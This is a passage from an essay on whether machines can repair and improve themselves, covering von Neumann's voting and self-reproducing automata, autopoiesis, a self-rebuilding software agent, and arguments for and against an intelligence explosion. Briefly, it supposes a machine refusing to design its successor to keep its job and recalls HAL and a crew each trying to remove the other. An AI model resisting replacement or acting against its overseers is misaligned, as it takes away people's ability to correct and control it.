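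Robots have started to do some of the physical repair work. In 2024, researchers at Microsoft described early robots for handling the optical connectors that join data-centre machines, which often fail because of dirt on the end of a fibre. Cleaning a connector restores it without a spare part, so a robot that does this well can keep cleaning connectors for as long as the robot itself lasts. The job suits a machine because there are thousands of standard connectors in a tidy room with flat floors. Replacing a burnt-out power supply would require different movements, a new unit to be manufactured and delivered, and a way to get the heavy old one out of the rack.

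## Who repairs the repairer

A robot that cleans the optical connectors in a data centre will eventually need a new gripper. A second robot could fit it, but that robot's gripper will also need replacing. STAR's designers faced a smaller version of this problem in protecting the processor that ordered the repairs, and they settled for having several copies of it vote.

There is a general argument that no machine can completely maintain itself. It runs as follows:

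1. Every part of a machine can fail, including the part that does the repairs.
2. A repairer that has failed cannot repair itself.
3. So every repairer needs another repairer.
4. That one can fail as well, so it needs a third, which needs a fourth, and so on.
5. No real machine has endlessly many parts, so every machine contains a repairer that nothing can repair.

Step 1 seems true of anything physical. Step 2 is a little too strong, because many failures are partial, and a robot with one broken arm might be able to use the other to replace it. The main mistake is in step 4, because "another repairer" does not have to mean a new one. If two robots can repair each other, the chain becomes a circle of two.

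Two robots that repair each other can still both end up broken, but this may take a long time. Suppose that each robot breaks down r times a year on average, that a working robot could finish m repairs a year, and that breakdowns are random and independent. The average time until both are broken at once is (3r + m)/(2r²) years. If each robot breaks down once a year and a repair takes a day, the average is 184 years. It falls to seven and a half years if a repair takes a month, and to a year and a half if the robots cannot repair each other.

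The argument shows only that a finite machine can't be certain of lasting forever, which is also true of a bacterium. But the two robots do need spare parts, a power supply that won't fail for both at once, and a way to tell which of them has broken down, all of which the calculation takes for granted. If each robot reports that the other is faulty, something else has to settle the disagreement.

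### Voting when the voter is unreliable

When two machines give different results, the usual solution is to add a third and use the majority result. But the component that counts the votes can fail too. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) calculated how much this matters, assuming that every component has a small, fixed probability of malfunctioning each time it operates, independently of everything else.

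Without correction, such a machine gradually loses its information. For example, if a circuit stores a single yes or no by passing it round a loop, with a 1 per cent chance of flipping it on each trip, the chance that the stored answer is still right after 100 trips is about 57 per cent, little better than a coin toss. Gács (1986) notes more generally that information in unreliable parts decays unless something actively maintains it, and that computing reliably with such parts requires a great many of them working in parallel.

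Now suppose that three independent machines send their answers to a voter. Each machine is wrong with probability p, and the voter misfires with probability e. The majority is wrong if exactly two machines are wrong or if all three are, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

The final answer is wrong in two situations. Either the majority is wrong and the voter passes it on correctly, or the majority is right and the voter misfires. Adding these together gives

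e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³).

If each of the three machines is wrong with probability p = 0.1 and the voter misfires with probability 0.01, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³ = 0.028. The final answer is then wrong with probability 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.028, or about 0.037, compared with 0.1 for a single machine.

The error cannot fall below e, because the second half of the formula is never negative as long as the voter is right more often than not. Even with three perfect machines, the answer would be wrong 1 per cent of the time. If each machine were wrong only once in a thousand answers, using this voter would make errors about ten times as common as with a single machine.

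More rounds of voting bring the error closer to the limit. With enough separate copies to keep the inputs independent, the error in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.037, then to 0.014 and 0.0106, and settles at about 0.0103. In general it settles at

½ × (1 − √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e))),

provided that the first machines are right more than half the time. The expression under the square root is positive only if e is less than one-sixth. With a worse voter than that, voting fails completely, because each round brings the answer closer to a coin toss, however good the original machines were.

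| How often the voter misfires | Error after many rounds of voting |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 1.03 per cent |
| 8 per cent | 10.7 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 31 per cent |
| One-sixth or more | 50 per cent |

One-sixth is the limit in the best case, when all the inputs to a vote should agree. A computer also has to combine different inputs, which makes errors add up. Von Neumann's method for protecting any circuit without loops needed components that misfire less than 0.73 per cent of the time. It tripled the number of components for every extra step in the calculation. A calculation with 160 steps would need about 2 × 10^76 times as many components, more, he reckoned, than the number of electrons in the universe.

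Engineers often deal with the weak voter by using three. Iyer and colleagues describe designs in which three voters each send a separate answer to the next stage, so that no single voter can ruin the result. But this only moves the problem to the last stage, where the three answers usually have to be combined into one action.

Von Neumann's better solution, which he called multiplexing, carries each signal on a bundle of thousands of lines and never reduces the answer to a single line. If more than 93 per cent of the lines are on, the bundle means yes, and if fewer than 7 per cent are on, it means no. Every operation makes the signal slightly less clear, so restoring circuits then mix the lines at random, compare them and push the proportion back towards all or nothing. No individual component matters much, including those in the restoring circuits. If components misfire less than about 1.07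 per cent of the time, a large enough bundle can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes. With components that misfire 0.5 per cent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines goes wrong about three times in a hundred operations, while one of 10,000 goes wrong two or three times in ten billion.

This gets rid of the single voter, but a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 times as much equipment to run for eight hours between errors. Von Neumann considered this impractical with the technology of the time, though not unreasonable for components as small as nerve cells.

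The bundle also has to act on the world, and if it does so by closing a single relay, that relay becomes the new weak point. A muscle avoids this because many fibres pull together. Likewise, a HAL-like computer would do better with dozens of small power supplies sharing the load than with one large one.

Voting and multiplexing correct errors but do not repair faulty parts. In von Neumann's model, components misfire and then work normally again, whereas a burnt-out part stays burnt out. He also admitted that it was unrealistic to assume malfunctions are independent. In a circuit with loops, for instance, an earlier error can feed back and reinforce itself, which was one reason for mixing the lines.

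In a Swiss project called Embryonics, a machine replaced its own failed parts without a central repairer. Scientific American's *Go Forth and Replicate* (2001) describes a stopwatch that Daniel Mange's team built from twelve small processors, four of which displayed the digits. All twelve held the same program, and each used its position relative to its neighbours to determine which part to run. Anyone could disable a processor by pressing a button marked KILL. Its neighbours then connected to each other, the one on its right took over its digit, and the other tasks shifted along until a spare came into use.

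The stopwatch has no equivalent of STAR's repair processor, so there is no single repairer to protect. But after eight kills it has no spares left, and it stops. George Musser, one of the magazine's editors, tried his best to disable a larger version, a wall clock with 2,000 units, but it kept working, although its numerals became crooked. The clock still relied on one central oscillator for timing, and it could not detect damage to the instructions that determined each unit's function. A British team in the same project proposed adding units to monitor the instructions and one another.

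### Machines that build their own replacements

To keep running after its spare parts run out, a machine has to make new ones, including parts for the equipment that makes them. People have long suspected that this process must eventually fail. A lathe is more complicated than the bolts it cuts, and a car factory is more complicated than a car. If a maker always has to be more complicated than what it makes, a machine could build only a simpler version of its own repairer, which could build only a simpler one still.

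Machines usually build things simpler than themselves, but von Neumann pointed out in a 1948 talk that living things reproduce without becoming simpler. *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the published version of the talk, describes a machine that could build a complete copy of itself. Such a machine seems to need a plan of itself. Because the plan is part of the machine, it would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

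Von Neumann's machine avoids this with three working parts and a description:

- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from a stock of elementary parts.
- The copier, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, tells A to build and then tells B to copy. It puts the copied description into the new machine and releases it.
- The description covers A, B and C but not itself.

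By the time B starts copying, A has built everything in the description, so the new machine lacks only the description itself, which B's copy supplies. Scientific American compares this to an architect who wants a new studio to contain its own plan. The architect includes a photocopier in the plan, and when the studio is finished, the builders copy the plan and leave the copy there. Living cells also use their DNA both as instructions to follow and as something to copy, a distinction von Neumann made several years before molecular biologists did.

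The original argument seemed to require endlessly many repairers in one machine at the same time. With reproduction, there may still be endlessly many repairers, but they can come one after another. Each generation has to last only long enough to build the next, so no more than two generations need to exist at once.

The parent still wears out. If its constructor has broken, it can't build a new one, and only a copy made earlier or another machine with a constructor can help. Reproduction keeps a kind of machine going, but it keeps HAL going only if one counts a new computer with HAL's design, and perhaps a copy of its memory, as HAL.

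The description is another weak point, because the copier reproduces mistakes along with everything else. Von Neumann noted that a change in the description of A, B or C would usually be fatal, but that if the machine also built an extra device, F, a change in the description of F would alter only F. A population of bacteria can survive mistakes that kill individual members. A single computer on a spaceship would have to check its description, perhaps by comparing several copies and using the version that most of them share.

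Von Neumann concluded from his machine that below some minimum level of complexity, machines can probably build only simpler machines, while above it they can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. By complexity he meant something like how much a machine can do, and he gave no number for this level. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes a passage in which he says that construction above this critical size could become "explosive", and proposes a similar threshold for AI that improves itself.

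Von Neumann's design is good evidence that such a level exists, since it describes a machine above it. It is weaker evidence that copying alone needs great complexity. In 1984 Christopher Langton found an 86-cell pattern that copies itself on a simulated grid, whereas von Neumann's own grid version takes up tens of thousands of cells. But Langton's pattern, a loop, can build only another loop. The general constructor in von Neumann's design is the useful part for repair, because it could build one gear or one power supply as well as a whole machine.

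The largest assumption in von Neumann's design is the stock of parts. His machine floats in a reservoir that contains large numbers of about a dozen kinds of elementary part, and it never has to mine or refine materials or generate electricity. He solved the logical half of the problem and deliberately left out the rest. A self-repairing machine on a spaceship would have only the parts in the storeroom.

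### Living things as circles

The robots, the voters and the constructor are all specialized for looking after something else. Some theorists think organisms avoid the regress because they have no such specialized parts.

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for self-making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that make components, and the components keep the network running and separate it from its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals from drifting away. Ribosomes, the structures that make a cell's proteins, contain proteins themselves, so older ribosomes make parts for newer ones. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than the factory itself.

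In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer simulation of the idea. A catalyst on a grid turned nearby particles into links, which joined to form a closed membrane around it. Links decayed from time to time, and loose links inside the membrane drifted into the gaps. Barry McMullin and Varela returned to the simulation in 1997 and found that the published description had left out a rule. Without that rule, the loose links tended to join one another before they could reach a gap. The catalyst is a more serious problem. The simulation is supposed to model a system without a special repairer, but every repair depends on the catalyst, which never decays and which nothing in the simulation could replace.

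Cells do make their own catalysts, so the circle is real in their case. But it breaks if any essential stage fails completely. A cell that lost all its ribosomes at once could not make new ones, even with its DNA intact, because making ribosomes takes ribosomes. The cell is protected mainly by having thousands of them, so it combines the circle with something like von Neumann's bundles.

The philosopher Mark Bickhard distinguishes two kinds of self-maintenance. A candle flame is an example of the simpler kind. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, keeps the temperature high enough for burning, and makes the hot gas rise, which draws in fresh air. But the flame has only one way of maintaining itself, so if the wax runs low, it cannot do anything to get more.

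Some bacteria keep swimming while the sugar around them is getting more concentrated, and tumble in a random new direction when it is getting weaker. They switch because swimming on helps them survive in the first case and harms them in the second. Bickhard calls this *recursive* self-maintenance, because the system maintains its own ability to maintain itself as conditions change. Grey Walter's tortoises similarly approached a bright lamp only if their batteries were low. But the tortoises could not replace their own parts, so recursive self-maintenance alone does not solve the regress. It does explain why a fixed routine, such as always fitting a new fuse, would not be enough for HAL.

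In work that began in 1958 and led to the book *Life Itself* (1991), the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen described how a cell would face the problem that each repairer needs another. Metabolism turns food into products with the help of enzymes. The enzymes wear out, so a second process has to rebuild them from those products. Rosen called this second process repair, although "replacement" would be more accurate. It wears out too and needs a third process to rebuild it. To avoid a fourth, Rosen showed that under certain mathematical conditions the products of metabolism could do the work of the third. The organism then makes all the components that carry out these processes, and takes only materials and energy from outside. Rosen called this being "closed to efficient causation".

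He then argued that no machine could be closed in this way. He used "machine" to mean, roughly, a system whose models could all be run on a computer, and he thought that any such system must depend on at least one maker that it does not itself make. If he was right, HAL could never contain everything needed for its own repair, however good its engineers were.

Critics have attacked both the proof and the conclusion. In 2006 Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho concluded that the proof was wrong, partly because it did not clearly define some of its central terms. A. H. Louie, a former student of Rosen's, defended the proof. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart challenged the conclusion directly by writing a closed system of Rosen's kind in the lambda calculus, a notation in which functions can take other functions, or themselves, as inputs. A computer can in principle run anything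 written in this notation. They added that living things might have further properties that are harder to compute.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument, and von Neumann's design supports them. It was a machine by any ordinary standard, and it could produce a new version of every part that produces anything. But a computable description of closure removes only a logical objection. A program can simulate a cell that replaces all its enzymes without replacing any transistors in the computer that runs it.

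### What Dalek could restore, and what it couldn't

Dalek, the software agent that can rebuild its own components, is a recent attempt to implement von Neumann's design. It has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a description of itself. Its version of von Neumann's extra device, F, is a language model with a compiler, which can write and test new parts.

Xie's test for self-maintenance is that the target was fixed before the repair began. The target can be a particular arrangement of parts, a job that some part has to do, or an ability such as copying. It can come from Dalek's description, from its history or from a person. Dalek has to make the repair with its own means of construction, but a person may supply the diagnosis.

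Dalek can detect one kind of damage unaided because it keeps one record of which parts exist now and another of which parts should exist. When the records differ, something has gone wrong.

In one experiment, Xie gave Dalek a new group of components, including a small program that echoed messages. Xie then stopped the machine, deleted the group's log and restarted it. Dalek reassembles itself from its logs whenever it starts, so the group was missing. The constructor checked the list of groups that should exist, skipped those still present, and rebuilt the missing one with the same program and connections. The new log started empty because the group's history was permanently lost. The constructor followed fixed rules and didn't need the language model for the repair.

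In another, Xie killed the process just after it recorded a message but before it could act on it. At the next start, the log showed that the previous run had ended without a proper shutdown, and Dalek then handled the waiting message. Restarting restores Dalek's structure but loses anything a component was holding in temporary memory.

These are real self-repairs, but they also show where the regress comes back. According to Xie, Dalek can rebuild a lost component only if the machine still runs, the program that receives change requests still works or has a successor ready, something is available that can write the missing part, and a description or specification of that part exists.

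The program that receives the requests is the clearest example. Every change to Dalek goes through it, including the installation of its own new versions. While it works, it can install a successor, hand over to it and shut down. If it fails first, nothing can install another one. A repairer can therefore arrange its own replacement only while it still works, and a failing power supply is likewise best replaced before it stops working.

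Xie describes a second way for the machine to be lost. Suppose a certain message makes Dalek crash. The message is in the log and still needs an answer, so Dalek tries again after restarting and crashes again. If a neighbouring copy restarts it, the cycle only repeats. The log lets Dalek recover from other crashes, but it prevents recovery from this one because it accurately preserves the message. Engineers could add a rule for skipping such messages, but Dalek does not have one.

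Either failure can end an individual machine, though its description may survive in its offspring. Dalek thus has a hard core, as STAR did, consisting of the program that receives changes, the basic software that runs everything, and the host computer. Von Neumann's design put the reservoir of parts outside the machine, and Dalek puts the hardware there, so in both cases the regress of repairers stops partly because something outside the machine never breaks.

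### Bach's complexity barrier

The software tester James Bach turned the regress into an objection to the singularity itself. Bach (2007), in *The Future Will Need Us to Reboot It*, argues that a program capable of taking over from humanity would need an even more capable program to debug it, which would need another program to debug *it*, and so on. He also argues that the more complex a technology is, the more often it breaks down. He predicts that progress will run into a "Complexity Barrier", where the energy and resources needed to keep things working approach infinity. Machines would then break faster than they could debug themselves. (Bach says that he was ready to reboot HAL as soon as it claimed that its series had never made an error.)

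The claim about breakdowns is partly right, because a larger machine built from components of the same quality will have more faults. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death, von Neumann roughly calculated what this would mean for the brain. Ten billion nerve cells, each firing ten times a second for sixty years, fire about 2 × 10^20 times. If a single misfire were fatal, cells could misfire no more than about once in that many firings. Von Neumann doubted that nerve cells were anywhere near that reliable.

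Von Neumann thought people can live for sixty years despite errors in their bodies because an organism ignores errors that don't matter, works around damaged areas, and repairs them later or abandons them. If it had to catch, explain and correct every error, he thought, it "would not run for a millisecond". Computers of his day stopped at the first error because engineers found faults by repeatedly dividing the machine in half, which works well only if there is a single fault. Modern machines are closer to the organism. Meta's training cluster, for example, kept running without its failed processors.

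The amount of hardware needed does not have to approach infinity either. Adding 25 per cent more lines to von Neumann's bundles made the 1952 computer about 1,600 times as reliable. A machine that has to perform ten times as many operations without an error needs only about 1,200 lines more than the ten or twenty thousand already in each bundle. The bundles have to be huge to begin with, but they grow slowly as the machine gets larger.

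The chain of ever more capable debuggers depends on the assumption that a repairer must be more sophisticated than what it repairs. Von Neumann's constructor is a counterexample, since it can build machines more complicated than itself if it has their descriptions. Dalek's constructor rebuilt the missing group without understanding what the echoing program was for.

But Bach is mostly concerned with bugs, and his objection is stronger there. Voting protects against faults that occur independently, but three computers running the same faulty program will produce the same wrong answer. A machine that copies itself will also copy its design errors. To replace the program with a better one, someone or something has to work out what is wrong with it, as Xie had to do for Dalek's faulty restart request.

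Von Neumann also noticed a drawback in how organisms cope with errors. Their method probably requires parts that can act independently, including several that can each take control in an emergency, and such parts may start to work against one another. Discovery had something like this arrangement, since the crew and the computer could each run the ship, and each tried to remove the other as a faulty component.

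In his replies to readers, Bach sounds less certain that the barrier will be permanent. He hopes for a gradual singularity in which "all the little reliability problems" slow progress and give people time to adjust. He also says that he can't take the idea seriously until he sees a workable test plan. A test plan for a repaired power supply is easy to write because the correct voltages are known in advance, but it is much harder to write one for a machine that is supposed to become more intelligent than its testers.

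## Self-improvement as the threshold

The test plan Bach asked for would be as useful to the machine as to its testers, because a machine that makes itself more intelligent has to recognise which changes are improvements. Most arguments for a singularity assume that it can do this, and that each improvement helps it find the next.

### A known state and an unknown one

The goal of repair is a state that the machine was once in or that somebody has already described. A HAL-like computer replacing its power supply can stop when the voltages are right. Improvement has no specified end state, though in case 5, where the computer designs a better supply, it can still use an agreed measure. A supply that turns 90 per cent of its input into useful current is better than one that manages 85 per cent, and none can exceed 100. Improving intelligence is harder to define because intelligence has no agreed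 scale and no known maximum.

Programs designed to improve themselves tend to rely on people to define how improvement is measured. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own coding software, relies on tests that people designed, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Methods in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers usually stop helping after a few rounds. In one 2024 study, models without outside feedback often failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

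Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design that could rewrite any part of its code, including the part that does the rewriting, but only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement, a result related to Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Practical systems instead make a change, run tests and keep the change if the score goes up.

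A program can change itself without improving, as some computer viruses do when they rewrite their own code. Yampolskiy, whose classification Zhang and colleagues adopt, distinguishes this from two kinds of self-improvement. In the first, a program improves within a fixed framework and eventually meets diminishing returns. In the second, it improves its ability to improve, and only this kind could keep a runaway process going.

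In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) classify research on self-improving AI by what a system can change. Ordinary training changes only a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A model that invents its own practice problems also changes its training data. Fully recursive self-improvement would extend to the model's objective, architecture and all of its code, which Weston and Foerster still described as theoretical in December 2025.

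It can be hard to tell how much of an improvement is the machine's own work. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes comparing a system that has revised itself with a frozen copy. If the revised system's score rises from 60 to 70 while the frozen copy's rises from 60 to 64, perhaps because the test became easier, the revision gets credit for six points. Chojecki also scores how much of the work the machine did in proposing the change, carrying it out and checking it. A system that writes every line of a change that a person thought of would score high for carrying it out and zero for proposing it. The scale has separate tests for expansion and for maintenance, which is roughly whether a system keeps working as its surroundings change.

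### Good's last invention

I. J. Good made the argument for an intelligence explosion at least three times. In the research report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could set a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would "clearly occur". Good (1962) gave a fuller version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was building a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could probably then build one with the potential of a human baby at many times the expense, and one with the potential of the baby Newton for slightly more. They could educate this machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

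The best-known version is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

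Step 1 is a definition, and step 2 is hard to deny. Step 3 almost follows. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design one better than itself. But the definition compares the machine with any one person, and thousands of engineers might have built it together. As a group, they might still be better designers than a single machine. Many copies of the machine would probably make up the difference.

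Step 4 needs more support than it gets. Each new machine might improve on the last by less and less, so that the series levels off instead of exploding. Good says the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but the closest thing to evidence for this is an estimate that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, they could probably reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. In 1962 he had considered whether machine intelligence has a ceiling, and thought it more likely than not that it has none.

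Good adds that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often omit this condition when they quote the sentence.

Good also considers a machine that refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He thinks this would not be much of an obstacle, because the machine could improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". For a HAL-like computer, the physical work of acquiring equipment might be the same as repair. A robot that can replace a burnt-out processor can also fit a faster one in the same slot. But somebody has to invent the faster processor first, whereas the replacement needs only an existing design.

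### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument that critics could attack one premise at a time. In Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

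1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. Each premise also allows for what Chalmers calls defeaters, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a decision to stop the research. A pause in AI development would therefore not refute the argument.

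**Premise 1.** Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain seems to be a machine made of parts that obey physical laws, so a detailed enough simulation should behave as it does. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, and engineers with foresight ought to be faster. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer could reproduce. If he is right, engineers might still build a different kind of machine that uses those processes. The philosopher John Searle holds that a simulated brain might have no mind, but the argument requires only that the machine behave intelligently.

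In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 make premise 1 much harder to dispute, at least for problems where a computer can check the answer. The results do not answer Riemer and Peter's objection that machines and people are not on a single scale. Chalmers avoids this objection by dropping the word "intelligence". His argument needs only some ability that systems can use to build other systems with more of it, and programming might be one. Other abilities will grow with it if they are closely enough connected to it, which is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

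The case for premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods are easy to extend, since programs and learning procedures usually have room for improvement. Sexual reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers observes that getting better at it does not produce more intelligent babies. A perfect simulation of a brain would likewise be only as intelligent as the original, though running many copies at high speed might help researchers find another method.

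The computer scientist Toby Walsh expected superhuman AI within about 30 to 40 years but no runaway growth. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he asks why anyone should expect to improve the learning procedure soon after reaching human level, since progress in machine learning has been neither quick nor easy. But he also reports that neural networks had recently become much better, mainly because people had made them larger and trained them on more data. A method that can be improved this way is extendible, so the example seems to support Chalmers.

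Walsh's point is a stronger objection to premise 3, which requires machines to make the improvements. He thinks people who talk of a singularity confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. A network that learned to recognise speech did not improve the theory of neural networks by doing so. Similarly, people can learn to play chess or speak French, but they find it much harder to get better at learning in general.

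Chalmers supports premise 3 with a step-by-step argument. It starts with the first machine that is more intelligent than its creator and calls the gap between them one step. If every machine in the series can create another that is at least one step better, enough steps will lead to superintelligence. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, which says that whenever machines gain intelligence, their skill at designing other intelligent machines grows in proportion. If a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, its successor should be at least 10 per cent more intelligent than it is.

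Chalmers names several ways the thesis could fail. There might be an upper limit to intelligence, or more intelligent machines might not be better designers. The gains might also shrink, say from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent. If they kept halving, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. Chalmers replies that the thesis does not need to hold for every machine or for ever, and that a hundred steps in one suitable kind of machine might be plenty.

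There is little evidence that the thesis holds even for a hundred steps. Chalmers points out that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person separated designing a computer from designing nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024) makes two objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The first is that one example from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still waiting, cannot show what would happen after many rounds of improvement. The second is that the example concerns skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and if so, the example counts against the link that Chalmers needs. Both objections seem right, though they do not show that the thesis is false.

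### How fast is an explosion?

Whether gains hold steady, shrink or grow makes an enormous difference over time, and a simple equation shows how much. Let I be the intelligence of the best machine at time t, and suppose that machines do the work of improving it. The speed of improvement is then

dI/dt = k I^p.

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p measures how strongly greater intelligence speeds up further progress. If p is 0, intelligence makes no difference and growth follows a straight line. If p is 1, a machine that is twice as intelligent makes twice as much progress each year, so the percentage growth rate stays the same.

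Suppose that I starts at 1 and that k is 0.1 per year.

| Years | p = ½ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |
| 100 | 36 | About 22,000 | No value |

All three start at 10 per cent a year. When p is below 1, growth continues for ever but the percentage falls. If p is ½, for example, it has dropped to 5 per cent a year by the time I reaches 4. When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential and stays at 10 per cent. When p is above 1, the percentage rises, and I becomes infinite on a definite date.

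To find the date, divide both sides of the equation by I^p and add up the changes from the starting value I₀. This gives

kt = (I₀^(1−p) − I^(1−p)) / (p − 1).

As I grows without limit, the term I^(1−p) shrinks to nothing, which leaves

t = 1 / ((p − 1) k I₀^(p−1)).

With p = 2, k = 0.1 and I₀ = 1, I becomes infinite after ten years. The first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take ten years. With p = 1.1, I becomes infinite after 100 years, and with p = 1.01 after 1,000. A value of p just above 1 would therefore make little difference to anyone alive today.

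Kendiukhov uses the same equation with p = 2, but adds an earlier stage in which people do the designing. Human intelligence stays constant, so machine intelligence grows only exponentially in this stage. If machine intelligence is measured by processor speed, starts at a hundredth of the human level and doubles every 18 months, it reaches the human level after about ten years. The machines then take over the designing, and their intelligence becomes infinite after another 2.2 years. Misjudging the human level by a factor of ten would shift the date by only about five years. The choice of p matters far more. If the percentage growth rate rose only with the logarithm of the designer's intelligence, growth would still be faster than exponential, but intelligence would never become infinite.

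The proportionality thesis alone does not lead to infinity. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last and takes equally long to build, growth is exponential. For anything faster, the generations have to get shorter. Yudkowsky gave a simple version in 1996, which Chalmers repeats. Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers. When the designers are themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, but the designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year. After that come six months, three months and so on:

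2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers adds that if each generation were also 10 per cent more intelligent, intelligence would become infinite at the same moment.

No real machine could keep up with this schedule. Machines that improve by 10 per cent a generation need 49 generations to become a hundred times as intelligent. They would have less than a quarter of a microsecond to design and build the last generation, and in that time no signal could travel even 70 metres. More generally, relativity limits how fast information can move, quantum mechanics limits how much computing a piece of matter can do, and any region the machines can reach contains a finite amount of energy.

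These limits rule out infinite growth, but not an intelligence explosion. Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical maximum, so a process that stopped far short of infinity could still far surpass human intelligence.

A famous model of world population, published in 1960, predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Thorstad uses it as an example of accelerating growth that did not last. Population had been growing faster and faster for a long time, rising from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but then the growth slowed. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the total levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

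### Do good ideas run out?

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after eighteen. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four further reasons for doubt.

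Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, the number had fallen to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because the industry kept spending more on research as that research became eighteen times less productive. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond. Anglers catch the easy fish first, so a robot that took over would have only the harder ones left to catch.

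A single slow step can also hold up everything else. If a machine speeds up nine-tenths of a process and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. In AI research, the slow steps might include building chip factories and power stations. Chips also face physical limits, since transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes chips harder to cool.

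Thorstad's last reason is that added computing power seems to produce smaller and smaller gains in intelligence. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which few people would claim.

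Walsh adds a limit from mathematics. Some problems become twice as hard with each added item, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more. Walsh admits that programs often find good approximate answers to such problems, and that the worst cases may be rare in practice.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes economists who found that research productivity is falling sharply. It also quotes a counter-argument from Erdil and Besiroglu, who model the economic effects of AI. They point out that explosive growth is possible even if ideas get harder to find, as long as this doesn't happen too quickly.

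Suppose that machines do the research, so the pace of research grows in proportion to their intelligence. If each doubling of intelligence requires twice as much research as the last, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If it requires more than twice as much, each doubling takes longer than the last. If it requires only one and a half times as much, each doubling comes sooner, even though each idea is harder to find than the one before.

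Thorstad's own figures for chips suggest that the required effort can rise quite slowly. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold, while the research needed to keep up the pace grew eighteen-fold, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the last. Progress would have become far faster if the number of chip researchers had risen in step with the number of transistors, but the researchers were people, and their numbers could not grow that quickly.

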